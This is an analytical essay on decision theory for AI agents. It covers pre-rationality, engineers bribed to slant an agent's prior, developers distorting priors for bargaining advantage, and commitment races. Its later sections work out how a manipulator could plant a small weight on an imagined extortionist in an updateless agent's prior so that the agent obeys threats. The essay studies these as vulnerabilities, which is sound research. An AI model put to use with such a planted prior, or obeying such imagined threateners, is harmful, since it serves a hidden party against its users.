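5. Ordinary origins do not work this way. Under Mendel's rules, siblings draw their genes at random, so nobody inherits a gene for optimism because optimism is warranted.
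6. An agent that accepts such an account of its origins therefore cannot rationally keep a prior that depends on the luck of the draw.

The argument depends mainly on the pre-rationality condition. Hanson defends it in a later post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, by imagining someone who learns that a probe in their brain randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago. They would probably want to reverse the change, so some origins seem to justify a belief less than others.

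In *Re-understanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*, Dai applies the condition to an AI. A programmer tosses coin B and, depending on the result, gives the AI a prior probability of either 0.6 or 0.4 that another coin, A, will land heads. Pre-rationality requires the pre-prior to assign heads on A a probability of 0.6 if the AI received the first prior and 0.4 if it received the second. But the coins are independent, so the probability should be the same whichever prior the AI received. The AI can therefore be pre-rational only if it believes, despite everything the programmer tells it, that the coins are linked.

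Hanson's condition applies in the same way to bribery, which he does not discuss. Suppose the energy agent gets odds of 1 to 50 if a music-loving sponsor pays the engineer, and 1 to 200 otherwise. To keep 1 to 50 and be pre-rational, the agent must believe that the odds of a payment were four times as high in the music lover's world as in the client's. If the sponsor's decision to pay is unrelated to which world is actual, the agent has no reason to believe this.

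### Objections to Hanson

A commenter on Dai's post used an example to show how much the condition rules out. A lottery gives away kits for building AIs. Rational Riana wins one and gives her AI a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 that any given lottery ticket will win. If Superstitious Sally had won the kit instead, she would have built an AI that gave her own next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows all this and regards Sally's as simply mistaken. That seems perfectly reasonable, but it means Riana's AI is not pre-rational by Hanson's definition. Hanson accepted this and said he mainly wanted to show that sane people who commonly believe each other sane cannot attribute their disagreements to different priors.

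This seriously limits the condition as a test for tampering. Suppose an engineer refuses the sponsor's money and writes 1 to 200, and the agent learns that a less honest engineer would have written 1 to 50. The agent then knows that its prior could have been different for reasons unrelated to the truth, so it fails the condition just as the bribed engineer's agent does.

In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai objected that the same reasoning would apply to values. If an agent should treat its prior as information about how it came to exist, it should treat its utility function the same way. All the versions of itself that might have existed would then need the same values, which Dai considered absurd. Hanson answered that beliefs are about the world, so they should not change when only the believer changes, whereas values are about the agent and may differ.

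Hanson's answer assumes that the prior is a belief. If a prior instead measures how much the agent cares about each world, it is one of the agent's values, and the agent has no more reason to give it up than any other value its makers chose. The agent's behaviour cannot show whether the prior is a belief or a value, because behaviour depends only on the product of probability and utility. Hanson acknowledges this in his later post, but replies that calling an event unlikely means something different from calling its outcome unimportant. The difference is clear enough for rain tomorrow, but less clear for a world that an updateless agent still counts in its decisions despite knowing it is not actual.

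In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, Demski shares Hanson's intuition that something is wrong with a robot that knows a coin toss set its prior and accepts this. But the robot has no pre-prior, and Demski doubts that a condition about pre-priors can constrain an agent that doesn't reason with one. He also reports Yudkowsky's view that all justification has to stop somewhere, so discovering bias in the process that produced a prior is not enough reason to abandon it.

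Dai also complained that Hanson does not explain how an agent could become pre-rational. Hanson suggested that it should change its prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai replied that the AI with the 0.6 prior would end up with 0.6 again, because its pre-prior also gives heads a probability of 0.6. Hanson later said that finding a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point was too hard a problem to solve all at once. Demski agreed that nobody should demand a method at the outset, just as nobody should have expected John Nash to explain how players reach his equilibrium in game theory when he proposed it. But if nobody ever found a method, Demski would count that against pre-rationality.

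An updateless agent would also have trouble following Hanson's argument, which requires an agent to update on facts about its origin. Its policy already covers what to do if it learns of the bribe. If the music lover rewards only an agent that would keep making music after finding out, the reward is still large enough at odds of 1 to 50 to justify doing so. The agent therefore continues to make music even after reading the engineer's confession.

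### Whether an agent can object to its own prior

The imaginary critic in Demski's dialogue draws on work by Ben Levinstein to argue that an agent will always rate its own beliefs as the most useful ones to have. When an agent judges possible beliefs by the decisions it expects to make with them, it usually ends up scoring them with a proper scoring rule, under which its current probabilities have the best expected score.

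Under the squared-error rule, for example, the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0. The AI that gives heads a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 if it keeps that probability, 0.25 if it changes it to 0.5 and 0.28 if it changes it to 0.4. The reverse holds for the AI that started at 0.4. Each expects a higher penalty if it copies the other, even if both know that their probabilities differ only because of a coin toss.

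Judging the two priors by a third would raise the question of who chose the third. Leike and Hutter prove that scores on a standard measure of intelligence can depend extremely heavily on the choice of prior. The measure scores an agent by its expected rewards across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Other universal priors can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, or bring any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the highest.

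Demski replies that the argument holds only for alternative beliefs that the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, perhaps because he has seen more evidence, without knowing what they are. Formally, she trusts him about X if

P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y,

where P_A and P_B are Alice's and Bob's probabilities. In other words, on learning that Bob gives X a probability of y, she would give it the same probability.

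Suppose Alice gives X a probability of 0.6 and expects Bob's probability to be either 0.9 or 0.1. To be consistent with her own 0.6, she must think there is a 62.5% chance that Bob's is 0.9. Under the squared-error rule, she expects a penalty of 0.24 from her own probability but only 0.09 from Bob's, whichever it turns out to be. She would therefore prefer to adopt Bob's belief, even without having seen it.

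The critic answers that Alice can then treat Bob's opinion as ordinary evidence and doesn't need to revise her prior. Demski points out that Alice would have to fit every set of beliefs Bob might have inside her own to work out in advance how she would respond to each, and she can't if his are at least as large as hers. An agent with limited computing power may therefore have reason to change its prior directly, although how it could do so safely is a separate problem.

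Demski's reply shows that an agent can have reservations about its own prior, but not that a manipulated agent will have them. Alice defers to Bob because her probabilities already link his opinion to the truth, and a manipulator who writes the whole prior can leave that link out.

The same difficulty limits another of Demski's examples, in which cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs. The robot's builders can set its probabilities so that it repairs itself when it sees evidence of a hit, provided the damage isn't too great. A ray strikes at random and will probably leave the repair mechanism intact, but a bribed engineer knows where the mechanism is and could disable it.

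### A lottery, an error and a bribe

Three engineers could each deliver the energy agent with odds of 1 to 50 for different reasons. The first leaves the odds to chance, like the drunk programmer in *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, who sets an AI's level of optimism by mashing the number pad. The second intends to write 1 to 200 but picks a programming language in which the other world's program is two bits shorter than expected, which quadruples the odds. The third takes the sponsor's money to set the odds at 1 to 50. All three agents spend the client's 100 units on music, and nobody could tell them apart by reading their priors.

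None of the authors discussed here considers these three cases together, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their views. The last column assumes that 1 to 200 is the correct prior.

| Source of the odds | If a prior is a belief | If a prior measures caring | If some priors are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | A groundless belief, but no lie | A gamble with the client's interests | A reckless departure |
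| Honest error | A sincere mistake | Carelessness at most | An unwitting departure |
| Bribe | Close to a lie | A betrayal of the client | A knowing departure |

All three views treat the bribe as the worst case, but Hanson's condition groups it with the lottery. In both cases the prior was chosen without regard to whether it was accurate, so an agent that learns of either has the same reason to distrust its prior. The engineer who made an honest mistake was at least trying to get the odds right. Whether the agent should trust its prior is therefore a separate question from whether someone behaved badly in setting it.

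The lottery is easier to correct than the bribe because it adds only noise. One commenter on Demski's post imagined people who set each prior probability by rolling a die and dividing by ten. Demski pointed out that replacing every roll with the average, 0.35, reduces the expected squared error. The reduction is about 0.029 per proposition, whether the proposition is true or false. A bribe shifts the odds in a direction somebody chose, and averaging over all the engineers who might have done the job won't remove that bias if the sponsor could have bribed most of them.

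The bribed engineer also hid the payment from the client. *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. By that standard the engineer manipulated the client, who thought the odds were an honest estimate. The engineers behind the lottery and the error need not have hidden any intention. Telling the client about the payment would have removed the deception and let the client refuse the agent, but telling the agent would have changed nothing, since it would have made the music anyway.

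Disclosure is also a flawed test for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulation even though they are hard to miss. A sponsor with enough power over the client could openly announce the slanted odds and still have them installed.

The views conflict if the bribed engineer sincerely believed the odds were 1 to 50 and would have written that prior without the money. The agent then has the prior an honest engineer would have given it, so the engineer has not lied about the odds. If 1 to 50 is also the correct prior, the engineer has not departed from the standard either. The client can still complain that the payment was hidden and, if a prior measures how much an agent cares about each world, that the agent cares about the wrong worlds.

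## Developers who choose a prior for bargaining advantage

The bribed engineer slanted an agent's prior at a client's expense, but a developer building an agent for its own use may also want to give it a prior the developer does not believe. This can give the developer a bargaining advantage, because some other parties will settle for less if they expect the agent to hold out for more. Choosing a prior is then a move in a game between developers.

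### Sending someone unlike yourself

Economists call it *strategic delegation* when someone gains by sending an agent whose preferences or beliefs differ from their own. Thomas Schelling described it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an extortionist employs thugs and sadists because victims believe a sadist will carry out a threat even after it has failed, when the extortionist might not. Schelling concluded that a rational player may benefit from choosing irrational agents.

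*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models this with two competing firms. Each owner gives a manager a contract, and the managers, knowing both contracts, then decide how much to produce. A manager maximises α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue, and the owner chooses α. Although the owners care only about profit, both set α below 1 in equilibrium, because a manager rewarded for sales produces more and the rival manager, knowing this, produces less.

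Fershtman and Judd note that a manager with this contract acts as if each unit cost α × c when its real cost is c. An owner could therefore get the same output by paying for profit alone and hiring a manager who mistakenly believes the cost is only α × c.

Suppose the market price is 100 minus the two firms' total output, and each unit really costs 40. Fershtman and Judd's formula then gives an equilibrium α of 0.7, which corresponds to a manager who believes each unit costs 28.

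| A's manager believes | B's manager believes | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| 28 | 40 | 448 | 256 |
| 40 | 28 | 256 | 448 |
| 28 | 28 | 288 | 288 |

Each owner earns more with the mistaken manager, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners hire one and each earns 288 instead of 400.

The trick works only if the rival knows about it, so an owner who distorts a manager's incentives wants everyone to know. If B's manager still produces the 20 units that are best against an accurate opponent, A's mistaken manager produces 26 and A earns 364, less than it would have earned with an accurate manager.

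*Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree* (Kyle and Wang, 1997) later applied the idea directly to beliefs. In its model of two investment funds, an overconfident trader can earn more than a rational one because overconfidence commits the trader to trading aggressively. For some parameter values, both funds hire overconfident managers and end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

Mutual distortion sometimes benefits the people who choose it. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners reward managers for restraint, so prices rise and both firms earn more. *Commitment in R&D tournaments via strategic delegation to overoptimistic managers* (Englmaier 2011) finds that firms in a research race can avoid wasteful rivalry if they all hire optimists. The results also depend on the kind of distortion. *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment* (Englmaier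 and Reisinger 2014) finds that owners who choose among biased managers pick aggressive ones even under price competition, where owners who use contracts would reward restraint. Whether slanted priors would harm the developers who use them therefore depends on the game their agents play.

A developer may also have an innocent reason to give an agent a prior that differs from the developer's own. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) studies an employer who hires an expert to gather information and has no rival to influence. The best expert is more uncertain than the employer, because the extra information such an expert gathers outweighs some bias in the resulting decisions.

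### Agents as moves in a game

Software suits strategic delegation because fear cannot make it abandon a strategy partway through. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that delegating decisions to autonomous agents seems to work as a commitment, since people cannot then change course in response to what others do. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating.

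In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study people whose learning agents repeatedly play a game on their behalf. The users play a "meta-game" in which each decides what to tell their own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan find that users generally have an incentive to misreport their own parameters to their agents, which can produce outcomes very different from what the standard analysis predicts.

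Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, gives a model that fits AI developers more closely. Each of several developers, whom he calls principals, deploys one agent at the same moment, and the agents act for them from then on. An agent is a learning algorithm σᵢ, a rule that turns a history of observations into an action. If σ is the full set of deployed agents, Vᵢ(σ) is developer i's long-run payoff. The agents are in a *learning equilibrium* if no developer would have done better by deploying a different one:

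Vᵢ(σ) ≥ Vᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every alternative σ′ᵢ,

where σ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's agents. Clifton assumes that each agent pursues exactly what its developer values, so any bad outcome comes from poor coordination.

One difficulty is that a game can have many equilibria. Clifton uses Chicken, in which each player can push ahead or give way, and both suffer badly if both push ahead. In his repeated version, taking turns gives the first player an average of 1.75 and the second 0.5. If the second player pushes ahead while the first gives way in twelve rounds out of nineteen, and they swap roles in the other seven, both average about 0.9. Each arrangement can be an equilibrium and is arguably fair, but agents built for different arrangements may both push ahead in the same round.

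The other difficulty, which Clifton calls the *prior selection problem*, concerns private information, such as what an agent wants or whether it can make binding commitments. The standard solution for games with private information assumes that all players start with the same prior over it, but agents from different developers have no reason to share a prior. Many priors may be reasonable, and observation does little to narrow them down.

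Clifton's agents estimate their models from data and don't have to be updateless. The problem is more serious for an updateless agent, because later evidence cannot correct its prior. Clifton was mainly concerned with priors that differ because nobody coordinated them, but his model also covers developers who make them differ on purpose.

### A threat that both sides regret

In Clifton's main example, one agent, the threatener, threatens to do something dire unless another, the target, hands over resources. The target can't tell whether the threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat. Let p be the target's probability that the threatener is the committing kind. The threatener uses its own value for p and assumes that the target shares it. A threatener of the committing kind makes the threat only if that value implies that the target will give in.

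Suppose the target loses 10 if it gives in and 100 if the threatener carries out the threat. The target's expected loss from refusing is then 100p, so it gives in only if p exceeds 0.1. Suppose also that the threatener gains 10 if the target gives in and loses 50 if it has to carry out the threat. In the table, the threatener is the committing kind.

| Target's p | Threatener's figure for p | What happens | Target | Threatener |
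|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The threatener makes the threat and the target gives in | −10 | +10 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | The threatener makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −100 | −50 |

Suppose the target's developer believes p is 0.3. A target with that prior will pay 10. If the developer sets p at 0.05 and the threatener knows it, the threatener makes no threat and the developer saves the 10. But if the threatener still assumes p is 0.3, it makes the threat, the target refuses, and both get the worst outcome in the table.

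The developer can calculate how sure it must be that the threatener knows the setting. If threateners who can't commit bluff by making the same threats, the developer estimates that refusing a threat loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. If the threatener reads the setting correctly with probability k, the expected loss is 30 × (1 − k) with the slanted prior and 10 with the honest one. The slanted prior is better only if k is above two thirds.

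The developer would do better still if the agent used a p of 0.3 while the threatener believed it used 0.05. The developer would then save the 10 when the pretence worked and lose only 10 when it failed. Clifton notes that a target would want to understate its p for this reason, so the two sides cannot simply report their probabilities and average them. He suggests that developers agree beforehand on how to compute a shared p. If both agents use the same p, nobody ever carries out a threat, although a target with p above 0.1 still pays.

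The threatener's developer can use the same trick. It can give its agent such a confident prior that targets give in that no observation lowers the agent's probability of this below 0.1. The agent then threatens everyone, much like an *unconditional threatener*, who makes demands and punishes refusal regardless of what it predicts the target will do. A target's developer who knows that such an agent is committed will keep p at 0.3 and pay the 10, since refusing would cost 100.

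Each developer therefore wants to fix its agent's prior and have the other developer adapt. If both fix their priors without knowing the other's choice, they get −100 and −50. Unlike the owners with mistaken managers, neither developer has a choice that is best whatever the other does. They are playing Chicken, and each would regret fixing its prior on learning that the other had done the same.

An agent that serves its own developer perfectly can still end up in this situation. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), which presents a general model of several AI systems acting for several people, therefore treats cooperation among the agents as a separate requirement from each person's control over their own agent.

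### A counterpart that sees through the developer

Fershtman and Judd's managers know each other's contracts, but the parties to an acausal trade have no contact, so a counterpart can learn about the agent's prior only by predicting it. If the prediction is good, it can replace disclosure, but the developer would have to actually slant the prior rather than pretend to. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes acausal bargaining as a setting in which many others observe your thoughts and act on them, so bluffing is impossible.

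Kokotajlo thinks this puts agents under constant pressure to commit before they have thought enough. He describes an agent that simply responds to incentives as both a bully and a coward, because it threatens anyone who might give in and yields to commitments it has learned about. Whoever commits "first" gains, meaning before learning what the other party will do, regardless of who commits earlier in time.

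A counterpart that can predict the agent may also be able to predict why the developer built it that way. Suppose two agents have to divide 10 units and get nothing if they disagree. One developer gives its agent a prior that almost every counterpart will settle for 4, so the agent always demands 6. A counterpart that treats the agent's behavior as fixed accepts, because 4 is better than nothing. The developer gains 1 unit over an even split.

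The counterpart could instead adopt a policy of refusing any agent that someone built to demand 6. A developer who foresees this policy expects to gain nothing from the slanted prior and has no reason to install it. Refusing would not change the agent, whose prior is already fixed, but expecting a refusal affects the developer's earlier choice.

In a debate around *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), participants compared a fully committed agent to a rock with an ultimatum attached, since nobody can negotiate with a rock. One commenter argued that refusing the rock's terms is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, rather than at the rock itself. When a developer gives an AI a slanted prior, the developer has made that earlier decision, so by this argument the counterpart is bargaining with the developer.

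The counterpart then has to predict much more than the agent's prior, because it cannot tell from the prior alone whether the developer was seeking an advantage or, like one of the three engineers, made an honest error. If the counterpart refuses only agents whose developers were calculating, developers will disguise their motives. If it refuses every agent that demands 6, it also penalises developers who made honest mistakes. The commenter expected the second result, because once disguise becomes common, others suspect all rocks and refuse them.

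The original post proposed that each party avoid simulating the other until it has committed itself. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, which is that a party could gain by making an exception for any agent that, before it could have known about the exception, had made itself unable to yield. Yielding to such an agent avoids a damaging clash and does not encourage others to do the same, since the agent's choice did not depend on the exception. A developer who slants a prior without considering how counterparts will reply could therefore gain an advantage that those counterparts would deny to a more careful developer.

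### Making the bully regret it

A counterpart that refuses outright loses its whole share. A milder proposal is to resist just enough that the bully would have done better to behave fairly. When two parties are dividing $10, Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests accepting a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demander expects slightly less than the fair $5. With a probability of 0.8, for example, the demander expects $4.80 and the counterpart expects $3.20, which is $0.80 less than the counterpart would get by accepting for certain.

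In an exchange with Martín Soto, who had written in 2024 about the limits of updatelessness, a commenter made a similar proposal for whole decision procedures, recommending that one treat the choice of decision theory as a strategic move. If Alice's program always gives way in Chicken when it detects that Bob's will push ahead, Bob's best choice is a program that always pushes ahead and makes this obvious.

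Alice's program should first look for a joint policy that is fair by both programs' standards. If it can't find one, it should maximize Alice's payoff while keeping Bob's expected payoff slightly below what he would get from the outcome Alice considers fair. Bob's programmer would then do better by cooperating.

Whether this deters a developer depends on how many counterparts do it. If a share s of them accept the demand for 6 with probability 0.8 and the rest always accept, the developer expects

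4.8 × s + 6 × (1 − s).

This falls below 5 only if s is above five sixths. If the resisters always refuse, a share of just over one sixth is enough, but a resister loses 4 units with each refusal. A severe penalty therefore needs fewer participants than a mild one, but each of them loses more.

Soto agreed that it is sometimes unwise to give the best response to what others have done, but he doubted that resistance settles the matter. He asked why he would still want to push ahead after learning that the other driver will. He would need to value fairness for its own sake, or to care about what happens in situations that did not come about. He also saw no guarantee that the other side would adapt to his idea of fairness, since it might make an "even more meta" move and punish ideas of fairness that are too far from its own. He thought the outcome depends on the priors the parties start with,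 as part of a more general trade-off between bargaining power and responding to what one learns. If he is right, developers can compete over those priors as well.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that meet and go to war because they had settled on different definitions of bullying years earlier. Each had resolved to punish bullies heavily, but one counted demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

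The two formulas can give considerably different results. Suppose A and B divide 10 units, and A has no use for more than 5. Nash's formula gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula gives each of them two thirds of the most they could use, so A gets about 3.3 and B about 6.7. If A insists on the first division and B on the second, they demand about 11.7 units in total, and each thinks the other is demanding more than its fair share.

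Mild penalties would limit the damage in such a case. If B proposes its division, A can accept slightly less than three quarters of the time, which brings B's expected share just below 5. The deal then fails about a quarter of the time, which is wasteful but much better than war. After finding the flaw, the 2025 post's author still thought his approach might keep a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster.

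### When the counterpart is merely possible

These penalties deter a developer who expects to lose something if a bargain fails. A merely possible being can impose that loss only in its own world. In the earlier example, T belongs to the space-rich world and S to the time-rich one, and each can produce 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other. Suppose T's developer already knows that the space-rich world is actual and gives T a prior that makes it bargain hard. T uses half its resources for itself and half for S, while expecting S to work entirely for T.

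T now produces 0.5 units for its own goals instead of none. If S detects the developer's manipulation and refuses the bargain, T's goals lose 10 units in the time-rich world, but a developer who cares only about the actual world loses nothing. S therefore cannot deter this developer. The developer has little use for a better bargain with S anyway, and would gain more by giving the time-rich world no weight. T would then produce the full 1 unit for its own goals.

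The penalty can still deter a developer who chooses the prior before learning which world is actual, or who cares about what happens in both. It can also affect T, because an updateless agent counts the lost 10 units at their original weight. But the developer also wrote the part of T's prior that describes how merely possible beings respond to slanted agents. An actual counterpart may refuse when the developer didn't expect it to, but T will take account of S's refusal only if its prior gives weight to an S that refuses.

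The developer also cannot agree on a shared prior with S's developer, because S's developer does not exist either. Clifton suggests such agreements for actual agents.

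## Planting an extortionist in the prior

In the last example, S could punish T's developer only by withholding help. A merely possible being could also threaten that, unless the agent obeys, the being will wreck something in its own world that the agent values. Theorists usually expect an updateless agent to refuse threats, but whether it does depends on which threateners its prior contains, and whoever writes the prior chooses them.

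### Threats and offers

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats between agents, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and destroys all of Bob's money, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Both do better if Bob pays than if Alice presses the button, just as two traders do better by agreeing than by walking away.

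The essay separates trade from extortion by comparing each with a default, roughly what each party would do if it were pursuing its own interests. A trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while an extortionist threatens to leave the target worse off and usually loses something by carrying out the threat. By default, Alice has no reason to touch the button and Bob keeps his money.

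An updateless agent's calculation doesn't treat the default outcome separately, so a reward of 1,000 for obeying and a punishment of 1,000 for refusing count equally in favour of obeying. But an agent that is known to refuse loses the reward a trader would have given it, while it may lose nothing to an extortionist, who has little reason to threaten an agent that won't obey.

Defaults are often hard to determine. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) asks what distinguishes a blackmailer from a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100, or from a barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95. For a merely possible being, the default is what it would have done in a world that nobody can observe, so the agent has to take the default from the prior. A manipulator could use this to get around a rule against yielding to threats. The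 prior could contain a being that helps everybody by default and stops helping those who disobey, instead of one that harms them.

### Why refusing works, and against whom

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the standard argument for refusing blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer can predict what an agent will do. An agent that judges each act separately will pay once it has been threatened, because refusing would be worse than paying. The blackmailer foresees this and makes the threat. If the blackmailer foresees that the agent would refuse, it makes no threat. Refusing is therefore the better policy, so an updateless agent refuses. Even an agent that would otherwise pay has a reason to buy a way of binding itself to refuse if it learns that someone is about to steal its source code.

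The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz lists blackmail as a standard example of a situation where it would be better to be irrational. In his version, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion and is considering blackmail. Donald could refuse and expose her, but he would also expose himself. If Stormy is sure he would do this, she has nothing to gain by threatening him.

Stormy is a *strategic threatener*, someone who makes a threat only if they predict that the target will give in. The argument works against her because her decision depends on Donald's policy. It fails against an unconditional threatener, who makes the threat whatever the target's policy is. Refusing does not prevent the threat, so the agent suffers the punishment, which is worse than giving in.

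Better prediction doesn't determine which side wins. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two agents who can read each other's source code, and finds no obvious solution even then. The target might refuse and thereby discourage the threat, but the threatener might just as well commit to punishing refusal, and the target might see this and give in.

### A small weight that reverses the policy

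A hypothetical example shows how little it takes to undo the argument for refusing. An agent's prior gives weight s to meeting a strategic threatener and q to meeting an unconditional one. The agent loses c if it gives in and h if it is punished for refusing. It can't tell the two threateners apart, since a strategic one gains by posing as an unconditional one.

If the agent's policy is to refuse, strategic threateners leave it alone and it loses q × h in expectation. If its policy is to comply, both kinds threaten it and it loses (s + q) × c. Complying is therefore better when

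q × h > (s + q) × c.

With c = 10, h = 1,000 and s = 0.05, this happens once q exceeds about 0.0005.

| Weight q of the unconditional threatener | Expected loss from refusing | Expected loss from complying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Refuse |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.501 | Refuse |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.51 | Comply |
| 0.01 | 10.00 | 0.60 | Comply |

A manipulator who raises q from 0.0001 to 0.001 shifts less than a tenth of a percentage point of prior probability. The agent then pays every threatener it cannot identify, including the strategic ones that its old policy would have deterred.

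Equivalently, the agent complies when the share of threateners who are unconditional, q/(s + q), exceeds c/h. This threshold is 1% here, and it would be 0.01% if the punishment were 100,000.

Prediction errors have the same effect as a planted threatener. If, 1% of the time, strategic threateners wrongly expect a refuser to give in, refusing loses 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.5, the same as complying loses when q is zero. A manipulator could therefore leave the prior weights on the threateners unchanged and instead make the agent underestimate how well they predict it.

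The agent might do better by complying only some of the time, as in Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands. Suppose, as in Clifton's example, that a threatener gains 10 when the target gives in and loses 50 when it has to punish. A strategic threatener stays away if the target complies slightly less than five times in six. At that rate the agent loses about 175 × q, all of it to unconditional threateners. This is less than it would lose by always refusing, however small q is, and less than it would lose by always complying if q is below about 0.003. An agent that can randomise is therefore harder for strategic threateners to exploit, but any planted weight makes it give in to some demands.

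### Threats from worlds that are not actual

In the cases so far, the agent meets its threatener, and evidence can still protect it. If the agent can prove that a particular threatener is strategic, it can adopt a policy of refusing only in those cases, because this doesn't affect what unconditional threateners do elsewhere.

A manipulator can block this escape by planting in the prior a being that punishes the agent in one world for its conduct in another. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" case, in which a powerful Omega destroys any agent it judges to be using a particular decision theory. A similar being could punish any agent whose policy is to refuse strategic threateners, even when the agent has identified them. The agent would then lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by obeying and q × 1,000 by disobeying, so it would obey if q exceeded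 0.0005, even if it had proof that this being does not exist in the actual world.

A merely possible being can also demand a service directly, without any threatener appearing in the actual world. The agent then compares q × h with its loss from performing the service multiplied by the combined weight of the worlds where it would have to do so. A manipulator can therefore plant a smaller weight by having the being make its demand in a narrower set of worlds. If the being demands the service nearly everywhere, q has to be about 0.01. If it demands the service only in worlds where a certain company deploys the agent, and the prior gives those worlds a combined weight of 0.001, a q of 0.00001 is enough.

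### Limits on the punishment, and opposing threats

If nothing limits the size of a threat, a large enough one can sway the AI however small a positive weight the prior gives the extortionist, just as a large enough offer from a trader can. This is a form of *Pascal's mugging*, in which an agent accepts an apparently worthless deal because the payoff is enormous enough to outweigh its tiny probability.

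Bounding the agent's utility increases the prior weight the manipulator must plant on the extortionist. If the agent can lose at most 100 in any outcome, the threshold in the first example rises from about 0.0005 to about 0.0056. If the limit is 10, the punishment is no worse than the demand, so the agent never does better by complying. But a limit that low would also make the agent indifferent between a small loss and a catastrophe, and at any higher limit the manipulator can compensate by planting more weight.

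Gwern's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* proposes changing the probabilities by using a linear prior that bounds the possible losses. One way to apply this to threats is to reduce a threatener's weight in proportion to the harm it threatens. If a punishment of 1,000 has a weight of 0.0001, a punishment of 1,000,000 gets 0.0000001, and q × h is 0.1 in both cases. The agent still refuses because complying loses at least 0.5. This rule stops a threatener from gaining influence just by naming a larger number, but it offers no protection if the person who writes the prior ignores it.

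Adding a threatener that punishes compliance can also restore the policy of refusing. With q at 0.001, refusing loses 1 and complying loses 0.51. If the added threatener also imposes a loss of 1,000, any weight above 0.00049 makes refusing better again. A broad prior may contain many threateners with incompatible demands. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers several extortionists competing to threaten the same target, and tentatively concludes that the competition hurts them because the target would lose too much by giving in. This protection is fragile, however, because a manipulator only needs to give its own threatener enough weight to outweigh the opposing ones.

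### Whether unconditional threateners deserve any weight

The most natural defence is that a prior nobody had tampered with would give very little weight to unconditional threateners. Punishing a target that has already refused uses resources and recovers nothing, so an agent that does this regularly will lose resources over time, especially if its targets rarely give in and other agents retaliate. If so, a noticeable weight on such agents would itself be a sign of tampering.

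Limited computing power gives beings in other worlds another reason not to attempt extortion. One commenter on Demski's essay argued that it solves most of the problem of strange hypotheses. Agents have worlds more probable than Lizard World to think about. If the lizards face similar limits, they probably won't use their computing power to model our world, and without modeling an agent they can't punish it for its policy.

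Yudkowsky made a related point in a comment on Soto's 2024 post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He wrote that a rational agent should never have to avoid learning something unless a "perverse" agent punishes it for learning it, even though doing so harms the punisher's own values. An unconditional threatener is perverse in the same way. Soto replied that no rule for when an agent should let its actions depend on new information is right for every set of beliefs. If he is right, an agent whose prior contains many perverse agents may not be making a mistake by its own standards when it prepares for them.

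Such threateners could arise in several ways. An agent that values punishment for its own sake, like the sadists Schelling's extortionist hires, loses nothing by punishing. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* suggests that an advanced AI might rewrite its own goals to become better at making threats or resisting them. It could, for instance, make itself unable to tolerate an unpunished refusal. Some threateners also gain by punishing even when they don't collect, as mafia members may when carrying out a threat wins them respect.

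Agents built to threaten are weaker evidence than they seem. The builder may be strategic even if the agent is not, as with the developer who builds a hard bargainer, and a strategic builder who predicts that the target will refuse has no reason to build the agent. The agents that belong in q are those that value punishment for its own sake and those whose builders could not predict the target's response or did not try to.

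Even if these are rare, the agent's policy depends on how common they are relative to strategic threateners. The argument that extortion doesn't pay reduces s as well as q. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might renounce extortion because, from its original standpoint, it was as likely to be the victim as the extortionist. If many agents reasoned this way, s might fall from 0.05 to 0.005. The threshold for q would then also fall, to about 0.00005, because refusing would deter fewer strategic threateners.

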